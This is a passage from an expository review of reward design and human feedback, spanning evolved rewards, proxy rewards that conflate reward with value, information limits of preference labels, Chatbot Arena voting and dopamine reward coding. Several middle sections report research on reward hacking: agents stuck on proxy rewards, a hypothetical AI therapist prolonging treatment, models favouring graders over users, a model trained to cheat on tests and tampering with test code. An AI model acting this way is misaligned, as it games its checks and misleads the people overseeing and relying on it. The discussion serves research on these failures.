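where c is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same situation. With a reward for eating alone, the bird usually got stuck and ate an average of 1.09 worms in its life. With no reward at all it moved at random and ate 60.5. With the best reward they found, which had β₁ = 0.147 and β₂ = 0.989, it ate 408.7.

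Under that reward, eating earns a bonus of 0.147, while an action the bird has not taken in the same situation for ten steps earns about 0.89, six times as much. The designer cares only about worms, but rewarding the bird for actions it hasn't taken recently keeps it exploring, so it finds more worms. A bird that remembered which corridors it had just checked might not need this incentive.

In another of their experiments, an agent lived for 20,000 steps on a grid with two boxes, which contained food only during the second half of its life. Nothing it did in the first 10,000 steps affected its fitness. The best reward function found gave the agent 0.3 or 0.5 after eating, −0.05 in most hungry states, and −0.01 when it was hungry and a box was half open. The small difference between the last two values was enough to make the agent open boxes while they were still empty. When food appeared,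 it already knew where the boxes were and how to reach them.

Some other reward functions made the agent keep both boxes open even more of the time. They led to lower fitness because the agent didn't take the time to eat.

Singh and colleagues searched for good rewards for this task by trying 54,000 reward functions and estimating the fitness each one produced from simulated lives. The best reward, like an inherited taste, contains information from many lives that no single agent could have gathered. Singh and colleagues say that a simple reward for fitness would be enough if the agent lived long enough and its learning method could find the best course of action. *Shaping rewards*, which speed up learning without changing which course of action is best, would not help the bird, because the best course according to its faulty model gets it stuck.

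### A fruit picker who stays on the ladder

A search like this eliminates rewards that keep an agent opening boxes instead of eating, because it scores each reward by the fitness that results. A designer who rewards whatever looks like progress does not have this check. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even a small reward for a means to an end can then lead to the worst possible behaviour.

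The example has three states, which we can picture as a fruit picker on the ground, on a ladder, and holding a fruit. A day on the ground is worth 0, and each day there the picker has a chance ε of finding a ripe fruit and going up the ladder. A day on the ladder is worth −1. He can stay on the ladder as long as he likes, or he can take the fruit, which is worth M, after which he returns to the ground.

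Let M be 20 and ε be 1/15. If the picker always moves on, he spends 15 days on the ground on average, then one on the ladder and one with the fruit. He earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 17 days, or about 1.12 per day, which is the best he can do.

Now suppose the designer tries to encourage the picker by giving him a reward of 2 for each day on the ladder, a tenth of the reward for fruit. Taking the fruit now earns 22 every 17 days, or about 1.29 per day, while staying on the ladder earns 2 per day. A picker who maximizes this reward climbs the ladder and stays there. Under the true reward, he gets −1 every day, the lowest possible average. Any reward above 1.25 for a day on the ladder has this effect.

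The ladder is tempting to reward because it has a high *value*, meaning that good things usually follow from being there. Marklund and colleagues measure value by adding up how far future rewards exceed or fall short of the best long-run average, assuming the picker acts as well as possible from then on. Compared with being on the ground, being on the ladder is worth 16.8 more and holding the fruit is worth 18.9 more. A judge who confuses reward with value will therefore rate the ladder almost as highly as the fruit.

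Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy reward *conflates* reward and value if, apart from an even stretch or shift, it equals

(1 − β)r + βV

where r is the true reward, V is the value, and β, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1. With the numbers above, the picker stays on the ladder if β is more than about 0.13.

They prove that however small β is, the picker will stay on the ladder if fruit is valuable enough and ripens rarely enough. In a longer version of the paper, Marklund and colleagues show that ε below β/3 and M above 9/β² are enough. If β is 1%, for example, the fruit must ripen less than once in 300 days and be worth more than 90,000. Designers would most like to reward progress when rewards are large and rare, which is also when a small error in doing so can do the most harm.

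The error can come from designers who reward intermediate steps, or from human judges. Suppose judges compare two possible next steps and choose the one with better prospects. The usual method for learning a reward from such choices assumes that the choices reflect only the rewards within the steps. With unlimited comparisons, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant, so β is 1. If ε is 1/15, the picker then stays on the ladder as long as fruit is worth more than about 1.08.

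Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent with a reward learned from human feedback, and it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. If it earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a short time, curing the patient would end its reward, so it might keep setting short exercises and never move on to longer ones.

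The theorem applies only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect trouble in other settings where the real goal is hard to revisit and a low-reward step towards it is easy to repeat, but they have not proved a general result. They also think their definition of conflation is too strict to fit most real reward functions exactly.

The example also assumes that the picker finds the best way to maximize his reward, which is why he gets stuck. Singh and colleagues' bird plans badly, so a bonus for exploring helps it. A reward for a means that helps a weak learner may therefore become harmful as the learner improves, and a designer who tests the reward only on weak learners could miss this.

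### Is reward what the learner pursues?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that we shouldn't expect a trained agent to be like the picker, who maximizes whatever reward he gets. He summed this up as "reward is not the optimization target". In his view, a reward changes the learner but doesn't specify what the learner should want.

Turner mainly had in mind *policy-gradient* methods, which directly adjust the parameters θ of a network that chooses actions. The simplest is called REINFORCE. After the network takes action a in situation s and gets reward r, it changes the parameters by

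α × r × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network chooses action a in situation s, ∇ gives the parameter change that would raise the logarithm of that probability fastest, and α sets the step size. A positive reward therefore strengthens whatever in the network led to the action. The network doesn't need to observe r or have any concept of reward.

In Turner's example, pressing a button rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The rewards strengthen tendencies such as recognizing rubbish and moving towards it. If the robot later finds out what the button does, it won't necessarily want to press it, because no earlier reward has strengthened button-pressing. It might even avoid the button, since pressing it could make the robot stop caring about rubbish. Likewise, a person can know that a drug would be intensely rewarding and still refuse to try it.

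He also points out that natural selection favoured fitness but did not produce animals that pursue it. One possible reason, from Robson and Robalino's example, is that an animal that cared only about offspring would have too little evidence to act on.

This view implies that a learner's initial tendencies matter a great deal when rewards are rare. REINFORCE changes nothing when r is 0, so a robot that succeeds once in a thousand tries learns only from that success. The reward then strengthens every tendency that contributed to it.

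Suppose the robot begins by heading for rubbish on 9% of tries, for red objects on 1%, and for neither on the rest. During training all the rubbish is red and nothing else is, so both tendencies always earn a reward of 1, and the average reward is 0.1. If the robot has a score for each tendency and picks one with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score, REINFORCE raises each score on average by

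α × p × (r − average reward)

where p is the probability of picking that tendency. The score for rubbish rises by 0.081α per try and the score for red objects by 0.009α. The tendency that was nine times as common at the start also grows nine times as fast, although both earn the same reward.

The robot can learn the difference between rubbish and red objects only in situations where some rubbish isn't red or some red objects aren't rubbish. If such a situation arises on one try in a hundred, and the robot succeeds on one try in a thousand, it gets an informative reward about once in 100,000 tries. More frequent rewards would not help unless some came from those situations, which is why plentiful rewards did not teach the CoinRun agents to look for the coin.

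One objection to Turner is that rewards rarely match the intended task exactly. Wherever they differ, a capable learner that works out what will be rewarded earns more reward than one that tries to do the task. Training should therefore favour reward-seeking over time. The strength of this objection depends on whether the learner encounters such differences and tries to exploit them, which is less likely when rewards are rare.

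The online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* raises another objection, that a simple training method can produce a network that itself contains a more sophisticated learner. Its example is an environment with two options, where the one that pays sometimes switches. A network trained by REINFORCE in this environment might learn to change options after five failures in a row. If the good option pays half the time and the other never does, each failure doubles the odds that a switch has happened, so five failures multiply them by 32. A network that changes options at the right point acts as if it were estimating these odds and maximizing its expected reward. In this sense reward would be its target, even though REINFORCE itself never represents the environment or plans ahead.

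Turner's original argument is also harder to apply to language models, because it assumed that a learner acquires other goals before it has any concept of reward. A language model has read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so if thinking about the grader helps it earn a reward, training can strengthen that way of thinking. Turner has since acknowledged that he overlooked this, and he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He still doubts that ordinary training will produce systems that try to increase the reward signal for its own sake.

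The best evidence on this question comes from Højmark and colleagues, who also tested models with invented documents about arbitrary choices of coding style. One copy of a model read that graders prefer one style while users or OpenAI's leadership prefer another, and a second copy read the reverse. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints from the o3 training run tended to favour the grader's preferred style more than earlier ones did. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the models' choices changed comparatively little. They also tested a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on tests. The grader's stated preference shifted that version's behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

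These results count against reading Turner's phrase broadly, to mean that reinforcement learning wouldn't make models care what their graders reward. They are compatible with his narrower claim that reward is not by definition a learner's goal. Højmark and colleagues cite Turner for the point that a model can consistently earn high rewards without any concept of reward. Their test also can't show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or for some other purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals.

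The distinction may matter less for safety than it seems. A commenter on *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the* argues that some models want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to reward than to what people intended, so that tampering with the test code counts as a solution. Such a model might leave the reward signal alone and still be dangerous for similar reasons. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes other motives that are about as plausible as wanting a high reward for the current task. A model might want training to reinforce each of its individual actions, or it might want developers to deploy it, whatever reward it gets.

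### What a genome can specify

When rewards are few, what a learner comes to value can depend heavily on its initial tendencies. In animals, many of these tendencies must come from the genome, which also has a limited capacity. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each of which can hold 2 bits, so it can hold about 6 billion bits. The brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and perhaps 100 trillion connections between them. Identifying the neuron at the end of each connection would take about 36 bits, so a complete wiring list would need more than half a million times as many bits as the genome can hold.

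This rules out a genome that specifies an adult's values connection by connection, but not one that specifies a detailed set of inborn values, because a description of values can be much shorter than a wiring list. A 300-page book takes about 4 million bits as plain text. Even 1% of the genome could hold 15 such books.

In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Turner makes a different argument, about location instead of size. An engineer can't tell before training which of a network's internal units will represent trees. Similarly, a person's concept of death probably doesn't form at a predictable place in the brain. So even if the genome had room for an instruction to fear death, it couldn't specify which neurons to connect to fear. Turner infers that the genome can't directly specify many human values and biases, and that people must learn them.

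Turner and Quintin Pope developed this idea into *shard theory*. According to this theory, the genome provides fairly crude reward circuits, and a person's values are habits of thought that those circuits help to build, each active only in some situations. A child might come to value a friend's company because it often came with rewards, even if no gene refers to friendship.

One reply is that genes could locate a concept in the brain by using an example of it. They might encode a rough template of a tree and, once the brain has developed, strengthen connections from whichever neurons respond most to it. The genes would not need to specify in advance where those neurons are. This would work best for things with a simple, constant appearance, and it is harder to see what template would pick out death or dishonesty.

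*The heritability of human values* criticizes shard theory using behaviour genetics, the study of how far genes account for differences between people. If genes help explain why people have different values, the genome must affect values somehow, but it could do so without specifying any particular value. Genes might change how quickly someone learns, how strongly a given reward affects them, or how brain regions connect in early development. We can't tell from heritability alone whether genes act in these ways or whether some values are inborn.

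A commenter replying to *The heritability of human values* adds that a brain can learn from scratch and still have a lot of inborn structure. An image-recognition network may start with random connection strengths, but its designers have chosen which layers connect and built it to treat neighbouring pixels as related. The commenter also thinks that the inborn reward function changes as the body develops, as when sex drive rises at puberty. The genome can therefore influence values long after birth without locating a learned concept.

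Rewards from the senses avoid Turner's problem because the relevant nerve cells develop in predictable places. Every newborn has sweetness receptors on the tongue, and genes can connect them to the reward system before the child has any concept of food. Rayo and Robson give the example of mates with compatible immune systems, who seem to smell better to each other, although nobody is born knowing that compatibility matters. No sense organ detects how many grandchildren someone will have. This reason for animals to value food and sex doesn't depend on births being rare.

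## Theory and voting data: how much human feedback can tell a learner

A language model has no sensor for whether an answer is honest or helpful, so its developers ask people, often by showing a judge two answers and recording which one the judge prefers. The judge is then part of the reward channel, and this part also has a limited capacity.

### From values to a label

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) divides the human part of the channel into two stages. A person's values shape a judgment, and the judgment leads to a label, such as a rating or a choice between two answers. Each stage can lose information. Someone who cares about accuracy, kindness and brevity may notice only some of an answer's faults. If the form offers only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, it reduces whatever she noticed to 1 bit.

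The label can't carry more information about her values than either stage lets through. Mathematicians call this the data processing inequality. If her judgment contains 4 bits about her values and the form can record 10 bits, the label carries at most 4 bits about her values.

Cao uses Fano's inequality, a standard tool of information theory, to turn this limit into a minimum error rate. Suppose a person could have any of 1,024 sets of values, all equally likely, and each set requires a different answer. Identifying the person's set takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. If the feedback provides 4 bits, 6 bits of uncertainty remain on average.

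The learner now guesses, and p is the probability that it guesses wrong. Imagine that someone who knows the truth corrects the guess. Saying whether it is right takes at most 1 bit. If it is wrong, saying which of the other 1,023 sets is the right one takes just under 10 bits. The correction therefore takes at most 1 + 10p bits on average. Since it has to supply the 6 missing bits,

1 + 10p ≥ 6

so p is at least 0.5. If every wrong guess causes a loss of at least L, the average loss can't fall below L/2. For M sets of values and C bits of feedback, the floor is

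L × (1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M)

or zero if this number is negative. Lowering the floor to a tenth of L takes 8 bits of feedback with 1,024 sets of values, and 17 bits with about a million sets.

A learner that receives 4 bits can also have an error rate far above the floor. A judge who names the right set half the time, and a random wrong one otherwise, provides almost exactly 4 bits and leaves the learner wrong half the time. A judge who sorts the 1,024 sets into 16 equal groups and always names the right group also provides 4 bits, but the learner has to guess among the group's 64 sets, so it is wrong 98% of the time.

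### Do more labels help?

Cao concludes that more labels cannot lower the floor, because the formula doesn't include the number of labels. Whether this is right depends on what the labels are about.

The formula describes a learner that acts on one label. In Cao's model, each new label concerns a new target, such as a new person with her own values. A million labels from other people can teach the learner how to interpret a rating, but if everyone's values are independent, those labels contain no information about what the next person wants, so the floor does not change.

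People's values resemble each other. If earlier labels show that nearly everyone has one of just 32 sets of values, only 5 bits of uncertainty remain about the next person, and 4 bits of feedback lower the floor to zero. Cao's calculation treats all possible sets of values as equally likely, so it excludes what earlier labels reveal about the next person.

Labels can also add up when they concern one fixed target, such as a single user's values or the rules a company wants its chatbot to follow. Scarlett and Cevher (2019) explain in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* that if the labels are independent once the target is fixed, so that one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, together they carry at most the sum of the information each carries alone. Two 4-bit labels can therefore provide up to 8 bits, which lowers the floor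 from 50% of L to 10%. Three can provide up to 12 bits, and the floor disappears.

This rule gives only a maximum, so it doesn't show that the learner improves. We can check with judges who each name the right set half the time and a random wrong one otherwise. The learner picks the set that the most judges name, and guesses if there is a tie. In the last column of the table, each judge is still right half the time overall, but they share a blind spot. For 20% of the sets of values, they all name the same wrong set.

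| Labels | Fano floor on errors, independent judges | Actual errors, independent judges | Actual errors, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 0% | 38% | 38% |
| 5 | 0% | 16% | 25% |
| 10 | 0% | 1% | 20% |

So Cao's claim fails for independent labels about a fixed target. But if the judges share a blind spot, the error rate stops falling at 20%, no matter how many judges the developers hire.

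A version of the claim does hold when all the labels come from the same judgment. Suppose a judge forms a 4-bit impression of what matters and answers yes-or-no questions from it. After one answer the floor is 80% of L, and four well-chosen answers bring it down to 50%. Further questions can't lower it, because she has nothing more to reveal. The same is true of a thousand judges who all got their impression from the same misleading article, so more labels can make up for the narrow form of each answer but not for a misunderstanding the judges share.

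The best measurements of shared mistakes come from language models that developers use as judges in place of people. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, averaging N votes reduces noise only as much as averaging

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 in total, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges were worth 3.5, even when they were unanimous. Adding judges helps less and less, because the formula approaches 1/ρ, a limit that *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies to repeated ratings from a single model. With a correlation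 of 0.39, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6 independent ones.

These figures may not carry over to people, whose blind spots could be fewer or different. Human judges often disagree with themselves. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the typical rater in the PRISM dataset gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the similar pairs of prompts they rated. If such inconsistencies are independent, they average out. Correcting mistakes by asking judges to check their own labels would be harder. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped preferences that people had expressed between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed.

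Wu also corrupted the labels used to train reward models, programs that learn to predict judges' preferences and then supply the reward. With half the labels corrupted, picking the answers that the reward model scored highest was no better than picking at random. The scores still kept rising, so a learner trained on that signal would appear to be improving.

Cao suggests that something similar happens once a learner has extracted everything the labels contain about people's values. Further training can then only fit regularities in the channel itself, such as a judge's preference for a confident tone. Cao says this might explain flattery and reward hacking, but doesn't test it. Cao also derives an upper bound on the learner's loss from the same capacity. In the 4-bit example, the part of the bound that depends on capacity is about 1.18 alone. The worst possible loss is 1, so the bound doesn't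 rule out any possible loss.

### Equally good, or hard to tell apart?

Judges can also miss a difference because they don't look closely enough. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) studies reward models trained on such judgments.

Most reward models rely on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each answer a score s. The probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

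If answers A and B have equal scores, each gets half the votes. If A's score is 2 points higher, A gets 88%. The difference in scores equals the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's votes to B's.

Xing replaces the difference in scores with

η + βΔ

where Δ is the difference in value that the judge would find after considering everything relevant. The multiplier β measures how much of that difference gets the judge's attention, and η is a default leaning, for instance towards a familiar format.

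Consider two pairs of answers, with no default leaning. In the first pair, the answers are almost equally good (Δ = 0.1) and judges give them full attention (β = 1). In the second, one answer is much better (Δ = 2), but its rival's flaw is so well hidden that β is only 0.05. The product βΔ is 0.1 for both pairs, so the better answer gets 52.5% of the votes in each. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these votes would therefore score both differences as small. Xing worries that this will happen most often where it matters most, as when an answer is fluent but subtly misleading.

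More votes can help identify the better answer, but even unlimited votes reveal only the product βΔ. If judges noticed the whole difference of 2, a majority of three votes would pick the better answer more than 95% of the time. With β at 0.05, reaching 95% takes about 1,100 votes. Xing proves that the number of votes needed grows with 1/(βΔ)², so halving β quadruples it. If β is zero, each vote is a coin flip that carries no information about which answer is better, though recording it still takes a full bit.

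If β were the same for every pair, the scores would only shrink by a constant factor, the kind of even stretch that leaves preferences unchanged. Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, three answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. Suppose A is dense and technical, so judges compare it with the others only superficially, while the difference between B and C is easy to see. With 100 votes on each pair, the results might be:

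| Pair | Real difference | Attention β | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 60 to 40 |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 60 to 40 |
| B against C | 1 | 2 | 88 to 12 |

The majority picks the better answer in every pair. But when every pair gets the same number of votes, Bradley–Terry scores rank the answers by their total votes, and B has 128 to A's 120. The fitted scores are about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. A chatbot trained to maximize these scores would learn to give answers like B, although A is better and most judges preferred it to B in a direct comparison.

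More votes in the same proportions would confirm these scores. A more flexible reward model wouldn't solve the general problem either. Xing proves that if attention and default leanings can both vary freely from pair to pair, the same votes are compatible with any set of values.

### Cycles in Chatbot Arena

Votes can at least show whether any single set of scores fits them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds around a loop must add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. In the example above, they are 0.4 for A over B, 2 for B over C and −0.4 for C over A. These add up to 2, so no single set of scores fits. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) gives rock-paper-scissors as an extreme case, where each option beats one of the others and no scores can reproduce the results.

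Xing looked for such cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. After leaving out ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. The cyclic part, which the best-fitting scores left unexplained, was 4.2% of the variation in log-odds.

Some of the cyclic part is bound to be chance, since even a perfect set of scores would produce slightly uneven votes. To see how much, Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times, assuming the fitted scores were exactly right. The cyclic part averaged 2.5% in these simulations and stayed below 3.5% in 95% of them. It reached the observed level in less than 1% of them, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

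The effect is small. Using single scores loses about 0.003 bits per vote, and perhaps 0.001 after correcting for noise. No single loop of three models stood out. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the evidence weakened (p = 0.06), and it disappeared when the analysis also included pairs with few votes. Cycles could also arise without a lapse of attention, because the votes combine many people and many kinds of question. One model might win on coding and another on poetry.

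*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study of the same website, found a pattern that may count against the attention explanation. It analysed 1.8 million votes and compared closely related models with unrelated ones. Votes between closely related models were more lopsided than the models' scores implied, whereas they should be unusually close to even if judges struggle to see small differences. The log-odds were 1.37 times as large as expected for versions of the same model, and 1.26 times for different sizes from the same generation. For instance, the larger of two Llama 3 models won 64.7% of the decisive votes between them, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

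Bakshi and colleagues attribute this to similarity. Two recordings of the same piece of music differ in only a few details, so a listener's taste affects both equally and the better recording usually wins. Between a symphony and a jazz record, taste matters more and the vote is less predictable. Votes between related versions ended in ties more often than votes between unrelated models (44% compared with 35%), so some judges may have missed the differences and called a tie. But the effect remained when the analysis included all ties, at 1.21 for versions.

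This is evidence against the idea that judges find similar answers harder to compare. It doesn't refute Xing's equation, which allows any pair to have a high β, including near-copies whose few differences stand out. That flexibility makes the equation hard to refute with votes alone. Bakshi and colleagues use the same kind of multiplier but interpret it differently.

Neither study shows a reversal like the one between A and B. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected the scores for similarity, the order of the leaderboard barely changed. They also caution that Chatbot Arena gives each language model one score across all questions, whereas a reward model scores individual answers. A flaw that judges overlook in one answer could greatly affect a reward model but barely affect a leaderboard.

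One way to distinguish close pairs from hidden differences is to record response times as well as votes. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was nearer to a target angle. A choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was nearer but almost nothing about how much nearer. Response times carried about 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, averaging 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally near and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The same difference also affected some people's choices six times as strongly as others'. However, the participants could see everything they needed to judge the bars. A judge who never suspects a hidden flaw might decide quickly, so response times could mislead in the hidden-flaw cases that worry Xing.

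### Aiming for good enough

A learner can also have too little capacity, or too little time, to take in everything its feedback contains. *Rate-distortion theory* is the branch of information theory that deals with this kind of compromise. Let X be the full truth about what is best, Z the simplified version that the learner stores, and d(X, Z) the loss from acting on Z instead of X. The rate-distortion function is

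R(D) = the smallest possible I(X; Z) such that the average of d(X, Z) is at most D

where I(X; Z) is the information that Z contains about X, in bits. It gives the least a learner has to know to keep its average loss down to D.

For example, suppose the best setting of a dial is equally likely to be any of 1,024 positions. If all wrong positions are equally bad, being right half the time takes 4 bits, which is Fano's calculation in reverse. If the loss is instead proportional to the distance from the best position, the learner can use 4 bits to find out which of 16 stretches of 64 positions contains the best one, then choose the middle of that stretch. It almost never hits the exact position, but it misses by only 16 positions on average, or 1.6% of the dial. So 4 bits of feedback about someone's values might be nearly enough or far too little, depending on how bad near misses are.

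Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, built a learner that chooses its own target in this way. At every step it picks the simplified goal that best balances the bits it would have to learn against the squared loss of reward. The designer sets only the relative weight of the two. They compared it with Thompson sampling, a standard method in which the learner draws one plausible version of the world from its beliefs and takes the action that would be best in that version. When there are very many options, Thompson sampling keeps trying new ones in search of the best.

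In simulated choices among up to 250 options, learners with a stronger preference for simple targets settled on a good-enough option sooner, but if the preference was too strong, they never found the best one. With a moderate preference, they still found the best option, and did so more efficiently than Thompson sampling.

A learner should also aim for a more exact target when it has more attempts ahead of it. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) gives an upper limit on a learner's total loss over K attempts. One part of this limit comes from having to learn the target, and grows with the square root of the product of K and the number of bits in the target. The other part comes from accepting a less exact target, and grows faster, in proportion to K. A rough target is therefore a good choice only when the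 learner has few attempts left.

A learner with limited capacity gives up the least valuable details first. In *Deciding What to Model*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2022) imagine an agent whose every action affects many separate tasks, where the reward from task n is at most 1/n. With 100 tasks, the first ten account for 56% of the maximum reward. An agent that can learn only ten tasks should learn those and ignore the other ninety. It would then not learn to value any outcome in those ninety tasks over another, even though the reward signal covered them.

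With even less capacity, a learner may stop responding to what it knows. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2023) simulated a choice among three options with expected rewards of −1, 0 and 1, all uncertain, and penalized each bit of information that passed from the learner's beliefs to its actions. With a small penalty, the learner tried all three. As the penalty rose, it dropped the worst option, then the middle one, until it always chose the best. With a very large penalty, it chose at random. The random choice probably comes from stopping the calculation early, since always choosing the best option also uses no information and earns more.

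All these learners use the reward signal to judge which details they can safely ignore. If the signal comes from inattentive judges, the learner can ignore the wrong ones. In the earlier example, a hidden flaw made a difference of 2 look like 0.1. With the squared loss that Arumugam and Van Roy use, ignoring that difference would seem only 1/400 as harmful as it is.

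## Recordings from neurons: how brains encode reward with few spikes

To find out whether brains use signals like those in the economists' models, neuroscientists record from an animal's neurons while it receives rewards or chooses between them. A neuron sends information as *spikes*, brief electrical pulses of about the same size, so the information is in their number and timing. The recordings show reward signals that adapt to the rewards an animal expects. But in the most direct test of whether this adaptation distorts choices, the animals' preferences hardly changed.

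### What dopamine neurons signal

According to Alikaya, Rack-Wildner and Stauffer (2017), in *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates*, a rhesus monkey has fewer than 200,000 dopamine neurons. These neurons reach the frontal cortex and the striatum, a deeper region involved in learning and choosing actions. According to Schultz (2013), in *Updating dopamine reward signals*, 75 to 80% of them respond in much the same way. Unexpected food or drink sets off a burst of spikes that starts within a tenth of a second and lasts less than a fifth of a second. A fully expected reward doesn't change their firing, and a disappointing one makes them fire less or fall silent. This pattern matches the reward prediction error. If a light reliably comes before juice, the burst moves from the juice to the light.

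The size of the burst depends on what a reward is worth to the animal, not just on its volume. Alikaya and colleagues describe monkeys that chose between sure and risky amounts of juice. The monkeys preferred risk when the amounts were small and avoided it when they were large, which implies a utility curve that first steepens and then flattens. The responses of 17 dopamine neurons to unexpected juice followed nearly the same curve. Rayo and Becker's model also produces an S-shaped curve when happiness carries a steadily rising penalty, but the curve in monkeys may have a different cause.

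Another experiment provides evidence that the signal changes learned values. A monkey saw two pictures that predicted the same juice, and researchers used light to activate its dopamine neurons after one of them. The monkey came to choose that picture more often.

### Little room for bad news

A dopamine neuron fires about 3 to 5 spikes per second at rest and can reach 20 to 30 in a burst. Its rate can't fall below zero, so it has much more room to signal outcomes that are better than expected than outcomes that are worse.

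Suppose a neuron fires at random moments, averaging 4 spikes per second at rest and 25 in a burst. In a fifth of a second, it fires an average of 0.8 spikes at rest and 5 in a burst. A cell that treated three or more spikes as a burst would detect 88% of bursts, with false alarms in 5% of resting periods. But a resting neuron is silent in 45% of these periods, so one short silence is weak evidence of a disappointment.

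*Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Encode a Quantitative Reward Prediction Error Signal* (Bayer and Glimcher, 2005) reports that firing rates matched the prediction error only when outcomes were better than expected. A learner that relied on those rates alone would become too optimistic. Suppose an option is equally likely to give 0 or 10, and the signal for disappointments is half as strong as it should be. If the stored value is V, getting 10 raises it in proportion to 10 − V, and getting 0 lowers it in proportion to V/2. These changes balance when V is about 6.7, although the option is worth only 5 on average, so the learner would prefer this gamble to a sure 6.

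Schultz disagrees that the neurons signal bad news poorly. The length of a pause reflects the size of a disappointment, so measuring firing rate over a fixed short period misses some of the information. Almost all dopamine neurons also pause together, which Schultz compares to switching off the lights in a dim auditorium, a more noticeable change than tripling their brightness. If ten neurons like the one above fired independently at rest, all ten would be silent in only about one of every 3,000 periods of a fifth of a second.

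Neurons with a low resting rate can still signal bad news, but doing so takes more neurons or more time. Whether learned values end up too high depends on how strongly the receiving cells respond to a pause in firing. Spike recordings alone can't settle this, because some disappointments cause a brief burst, then a long pause, then a rebound, and Alikaya and colleagues say it is unclear how such a sequence affects dopamine release.

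### The energy in a spike

A higher resting rate would leave neurons more room to signal worse-than-expected outcomes by firing less, but it would also use more energy. In *The energy cost of action potential propagation in dopamine neurons*, Pissadaki and Bolam (2013) used a computer model to estimate how much, aiming to understand why these cells are so vulnerable in Parkinson's disease. During a spike, sodium and calcium ions flow into the cell, and molecular pumps then use ATP, the cell's main energy carrier, to remove them.

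Dopamine neurons need a lot of ATP because their output fibres branch so much. Pissadaki and Bolam estimate that the fibre of one human dopamine neuron is over 4 metres long in total and forms more than a million connections. Pumping out the sodium after a single spike would take about 94 billion ATP molecules, around ten times as many as in a rat. Their formula for calcium implies a similar additional amount of ATP. These figures exclude the energy needed to release dopamine and take it up again.

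Most of the energy the neuron uses on spikes goes to resting activity. A burst that adds four spikes uses as much energy as one second of resting activity at 4 spikes per second. If surprising rewards come once a minute, resting activity uses about 60 times as much energy as the bursts. Doubling the resting rate would let firing fall twice as far to signal a disappointment, but it would also nearly double the energy used on spikes.

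Counting spikes gives only a partial measure of the energy a signal needs. *Average firing rate rather than temporal pattern determines metabolic cost of activity* reports that, in a model of cells in the thalamus, a relay station for the senses, energy use rose in a straight line with the average firing rate, and the timing of the spikes made little difference. But energy use can also fall with little change in firing rate. In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) found that neurons in the visual cortex of food-restricted mice used 29% less ATP at their connections while firing about as often as before. Saving this energy made the neurons less precise. Their responses to tilted lines became 32% broader, and the mice got worse at telling similar images apart.

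None of these three studies measured the energy used by reward coding in particular. Schultz (2010), in *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, links reward coding to energy use, but only by argument. The argument is that if higher brain centres store predictions, lower centres need to send only the differences between prediction and outcome, which should take less energy than sending everything again.

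### Sharing out a fixed number of spikes

Schütt, Kim and Ma (2024), in *Reward prediction error neurons implement an efficient code for reward*, worked out the best way for a population of neurons to divide up a limited number of spikes and compared it with recordings. In their model, each neuron's firing rate rises along an S-shaped curve as the reward gets bigger. The curve's *midpoint* is the reward at which the neuron reaches half its maximum rate, and its *gain* is that maximum.

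Let P(R) be the share of rewards below R. A neuron with its midpoint at R fires mainly when the reward is above R, which happens a fraction 1 − P(R) of the time. If its gain is g(R), it uses about g(R) × (1 − P(R)) spikes per reward. Neurons with high midpoints rarely fire, so they can have a high gain without using many spikes.

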